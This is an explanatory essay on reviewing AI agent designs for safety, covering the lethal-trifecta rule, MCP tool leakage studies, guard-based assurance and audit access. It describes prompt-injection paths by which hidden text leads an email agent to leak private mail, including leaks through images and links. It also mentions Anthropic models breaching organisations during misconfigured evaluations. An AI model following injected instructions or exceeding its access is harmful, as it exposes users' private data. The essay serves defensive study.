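Mistakes in these parts cause harm. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations that people had misconfigured, and a reviewer can check a configuration by reading it.

### A rule for agents that read strangers' text

Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model will process. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a rule for spotting the most dangerous designs. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send information out.

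Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. It allows an agent at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property also includes making changes, so an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can delete messages but not send them would break Meta's rule but not Willison's.

Consider an email assistant with four tools:

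| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Reads private data | Sends or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | yes | yes | no |
| Search old mail | yes | yes | no |
| Look up contacts | no | yes | no |
| Send mail | no | no | yes |

Every column contains a "yes", so the rule flags the design. The dangerous path runs from a stranger's message through the model to the old mail, then back through the model to the sending tool. The reviewer assumes that the model might pass anything from any input to any output, much as Boeing's analysts drew every switch closed, so she doesn't have to guess what the message would contain. For an agent with 20 tools, she answers 60 yes-or-no questions instead of checking 6,840 possible sequences of three different tools.

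Removing any one of the three properties breaks the path. Limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders would prevent it from summarising the rest, and removing its access to private mail would make it of little use as an email assistant. The best connection to remove is usually the one from the model to unrestricted sending. The assistant can write a draft for the user to read and send, or it can write only to addresses the user has approved.

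The reviewer then has to look for other ways information could leave the system. Willison points out that loading an image or offering a link can also carry information to an attacker. If the assistant displays images from the web in its summaries, the design still has all three properties after the reviewer has restricted the sending tool.

Human approval can also fail. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. In other systems nobody asks for confirmation, because the tool's developer expects the application to ask and the application's developer expects the tool to. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) looked for this gap by reading the tools' source code without running it, and found tools that could destroy data and did not stop when confirmation was missing.

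The rule covers only some kinds of harm. An agent that reads only trusted documents can still misunderstand one and delete the wrong database. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agents that make mistakes, have excessive privileges or send spam. A reviewer also can't confirm from the diagram that a source is trustworthy, since a friend may forward a message that an attacker wrote.

### How many flaws such rules find

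The best figures come from a study of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, and sorted them by the same three capabilities. A language model labelled the tools from their descriptions, and three people checked the labels.

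From the descriptions alone, 5,666 tools looked risky. When the researchers ran the tools, they confirmed a risky capability in 1,062. The other 4,604 were not necessarily false alarms, because about 30 per cent of the servers required accounts that were hard to get, and others needed complicated setups or did not run reliably.

Only two of the 1,360 servers could bring in a stranger's text, read private data and send that data out. A reviewer who checked one server at a time would therefore pass almost all of them. But users connect several servers to one model, so most of the danger lies in the connections between parts, as with sneak circuits. The confirmed tools can be combined in about 38 million ways that provide all three capabilities.

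Zhao and colleagues tried ten such combinations, ten times each, with human approval switched off. Nine leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The tenth never leaked data, apparently because its tools were so unrelated that the model did not use them together. Most of the rule's warnings were correct in this small sample.

The result depended heavily on the model. In a further experiment with one combination of tools, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. By the 3/n rule, their failure rate is below 4 per cent for attacks like those. That bound doesn't cover a determined attacker, who can keep rewording the message until it works. But an assistant with no way to send data out can't leak it, however the message is worded.

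*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a program that searches the servers' code for dangerous paths. The program finds the function that handles each tool, marks the values that come from a request, and follows them through the code. It reports any that reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, without passing an effective check. It also traces outside content and private data to the tool's reply, because the model will read that reply.

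Hou and colleagues' program found 30 of 32 known flaws. In 15,452 server projects it reported 549 possible flaws, and reviewers confirmed 118 of them, or 21 per cent. That is a better rate than in Wagner's study of web applications, where 7 per cent of the serious warnings were correct, though the two groups counted warnings differently. Hou and colleagues compared their program with other static tools, so their figures don't show how many of the 118 flaws ordinary testing would have found.

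Other reviewers have written broader sets of rules. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that keeps its rules in a separate file, as Critic did for chips, and checks both a tool's code and its description. *Agent Audit* (2026) has rules for each of the ten categories of agent risk listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports a score of 0.727 for detecting four kinds of developer mistake from a written record of what each tool can do. The score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of mistakes found. If the two shares were equal, the method would miss about a quarter of the mistakes.

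Some products add information from running agents. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, calls its version toxic flow analysis. It combines an agent's configuration with data recorded while the agent runs, so it is only partly static. The consultancy Thoughtworks considers the method a primary technique for examining agents, but *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (Thoughtworks, 2026) places it in the "Assess" category, for methods worth exploring rather than adopting outright.

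### Trusting a simpler part

The rule for agents doesn't rely on the model behaving well. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same idea to AI systems in general. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers don't understand trained networks well enough to show that they contain few faults, so engineers should trust the network as little as possible and rely as much as possible on simpler components, called guards, that check what it does. The alternative is to make the network itself trustworthy through training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches, but don't think the second can yet support a strong safety claim.

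The work starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In one method, HAZOP, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". For the email assistant, "absent" might mean that a reminder never goes out, and "is a lie" might mean that the assistant tells a client a payment has been made when it has not. Neither hazard involves an attacker, so the rule about untrusted text would not cover either.

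Engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or make it less harmful, and analyse the new design. For example, a fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire, but the engineers must then consider what happens if it fails.

A broader method, STPA, also examines the people and organisations around a system. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a program that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These findings don't show how many incidents the analysis prevents.

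Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest example of a guard is for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A network flies the drone, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. To show that the drone will stay in the area, a reviewer has to understand the navigation, the guidance and the mechanism for taking over, but not the network. This review would not show that the drone will do its job or avoid obstacles inside the boundary.

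Reviewing the simple part also makes testing more informative. Without a review, n hours of testing without a failure give only an even chance of another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if a review has made the engineers 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. With that confidence, a new aircraft component that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year would need 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies. Experience from the first year would then support the case for the second.

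This is one of the clearest arguments for combining review with testing, but it depends on the 95 per cent figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Writing the argument down

Engineers set out the reasons for trusting a design in a safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For the email assistant, the main claim might be that no stranger's message can cause private mail to leave the system. It could depend on three smaller claims:

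1. The sending tool is the only way out. The evidence is a review of the code and the network settings.
2. The tool refuses any address that is not on the approved list. The evidence is a proof, or a review and tests of a few dozen lines of code.
3. Only the user can change the list. The evidence is a review of permissions.

A reviewer who knows about the web pictures can see that the first claim is false, without knowing anything about the model. The reviewer can also see from the argument that the safety case does not cover a user whose approved contacts include the attacker.

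Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend monitoring smaller claims while a system is in use. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it often comes closer without hitting anyone, its sensors or its safety case may be faulty, and engineers can investigate before an accident.

### When no part is simple enough

A guard can be simple only if it can detect danger by simple means. A drone's position is easy to measure, but a self-driving car's guard needs data on where pedestrians are, which usually comes from another trained network. If that network misses a pedestrian, even a perfect guard will fail to prevent a collision.

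Even then, a review of the ordinary software may be worthwhile. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it never worked out her path. A reviewer of the rules for combining the sensors could have asked what would happen if an object's label kept changing, though that question is easier to think of after the crash.

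General-purpose systems are harder still. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that traditional safety engineering assumes a responsible person who can take over, predictable behaviour, well-defined surroundings, and a complete specification before use. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject may have none of these. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite a text. A guard can't tell whether the model is helping the user to write in a second language or to plagiarise. They conclude that general rules built into guards can't provide assurance for such systems.

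The diagram of an agent can also become too simple to be useful. One tool that Zhao and colleagues found runs any command on the user's computer, so it has all three capabilities by itself. The reviewer then sees only one box, much like the microprocessor whose internals SCAT could not analyze. Meta admits that some popular uses don't fit its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

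Developers can limit what a general-purpose model is able to do when they deploy it. A system that gives medical advice doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, and an agent that runs commands can run them on a computer with no private files and no outside connection. These limits restore parts of the system that a reviewer can check, but they also remove some of the abilities that made the agent attractive, and they don't stop the medical system from giving bad medical advice.

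### What auditors can see

An outside reviewer also needs access to the design. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its answers will miss too much. They distinguished access to a model's weights and activations from "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Much of a whole-system review depends on the second kind. Casper and colleagues also suggested ways to protect trade secrets, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

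Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies host embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged to match it. An evaluator inside a company could in principle follow a design as it changes, but the benefit will depend on which records the evaluator can see and whether they can publish unwelcome findings.

The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, and it can demand their technical documentation. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other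 technical means, including source code. For the most capable models, the required documentation includes, where applicable, a description of how the software components feed into one another, which is close to what a design reviewer would ask for.

These powers focus on the model's supplier. A different company may connect the model to a mailbox, and the dangerous path would then appear in that company's diagram.

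### Would such reviews prevent incidents?

A rule may find real flaws without making systems safer, because attackers may use other flaws or engineers may ignore the warnings. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* similarly separates the question of whether a particular safeguard works from the question of whether engineers who use a design method build better systems than engineers given comparable information in another form.

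A simple first experiment would use past incidents. Researchers would collect the designs of agents as they stood before an incident and mix them with designs of similar agents that had no known incident. Reviewers who did not know which were which would mark the connections they would remove. If they marked the connections that later failed and left most of the others alone, that would be some evidence that the rules identify risky connections. The incidents would have to be unpublished, or reviewers might recognise them.

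To show that design review prevents incidents, researchers would have to randomly assign new agents to either a review or the same number of hours of extra testing, then count incidents over a year. If 2 per cent of agents normally had a serious incident each year and review halved that rate, the study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

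The experiment could use fewer agents if it counted warning signs, like the car passing too close to pedestrians, instead of serious incidents. If 20 per cent of agents normally took some unauthorised but harmless action in a year, and review halved that figure, about 200 agents in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to record these actions in the same way in both groups, and check that agents with more of them also had serious incidents more often.
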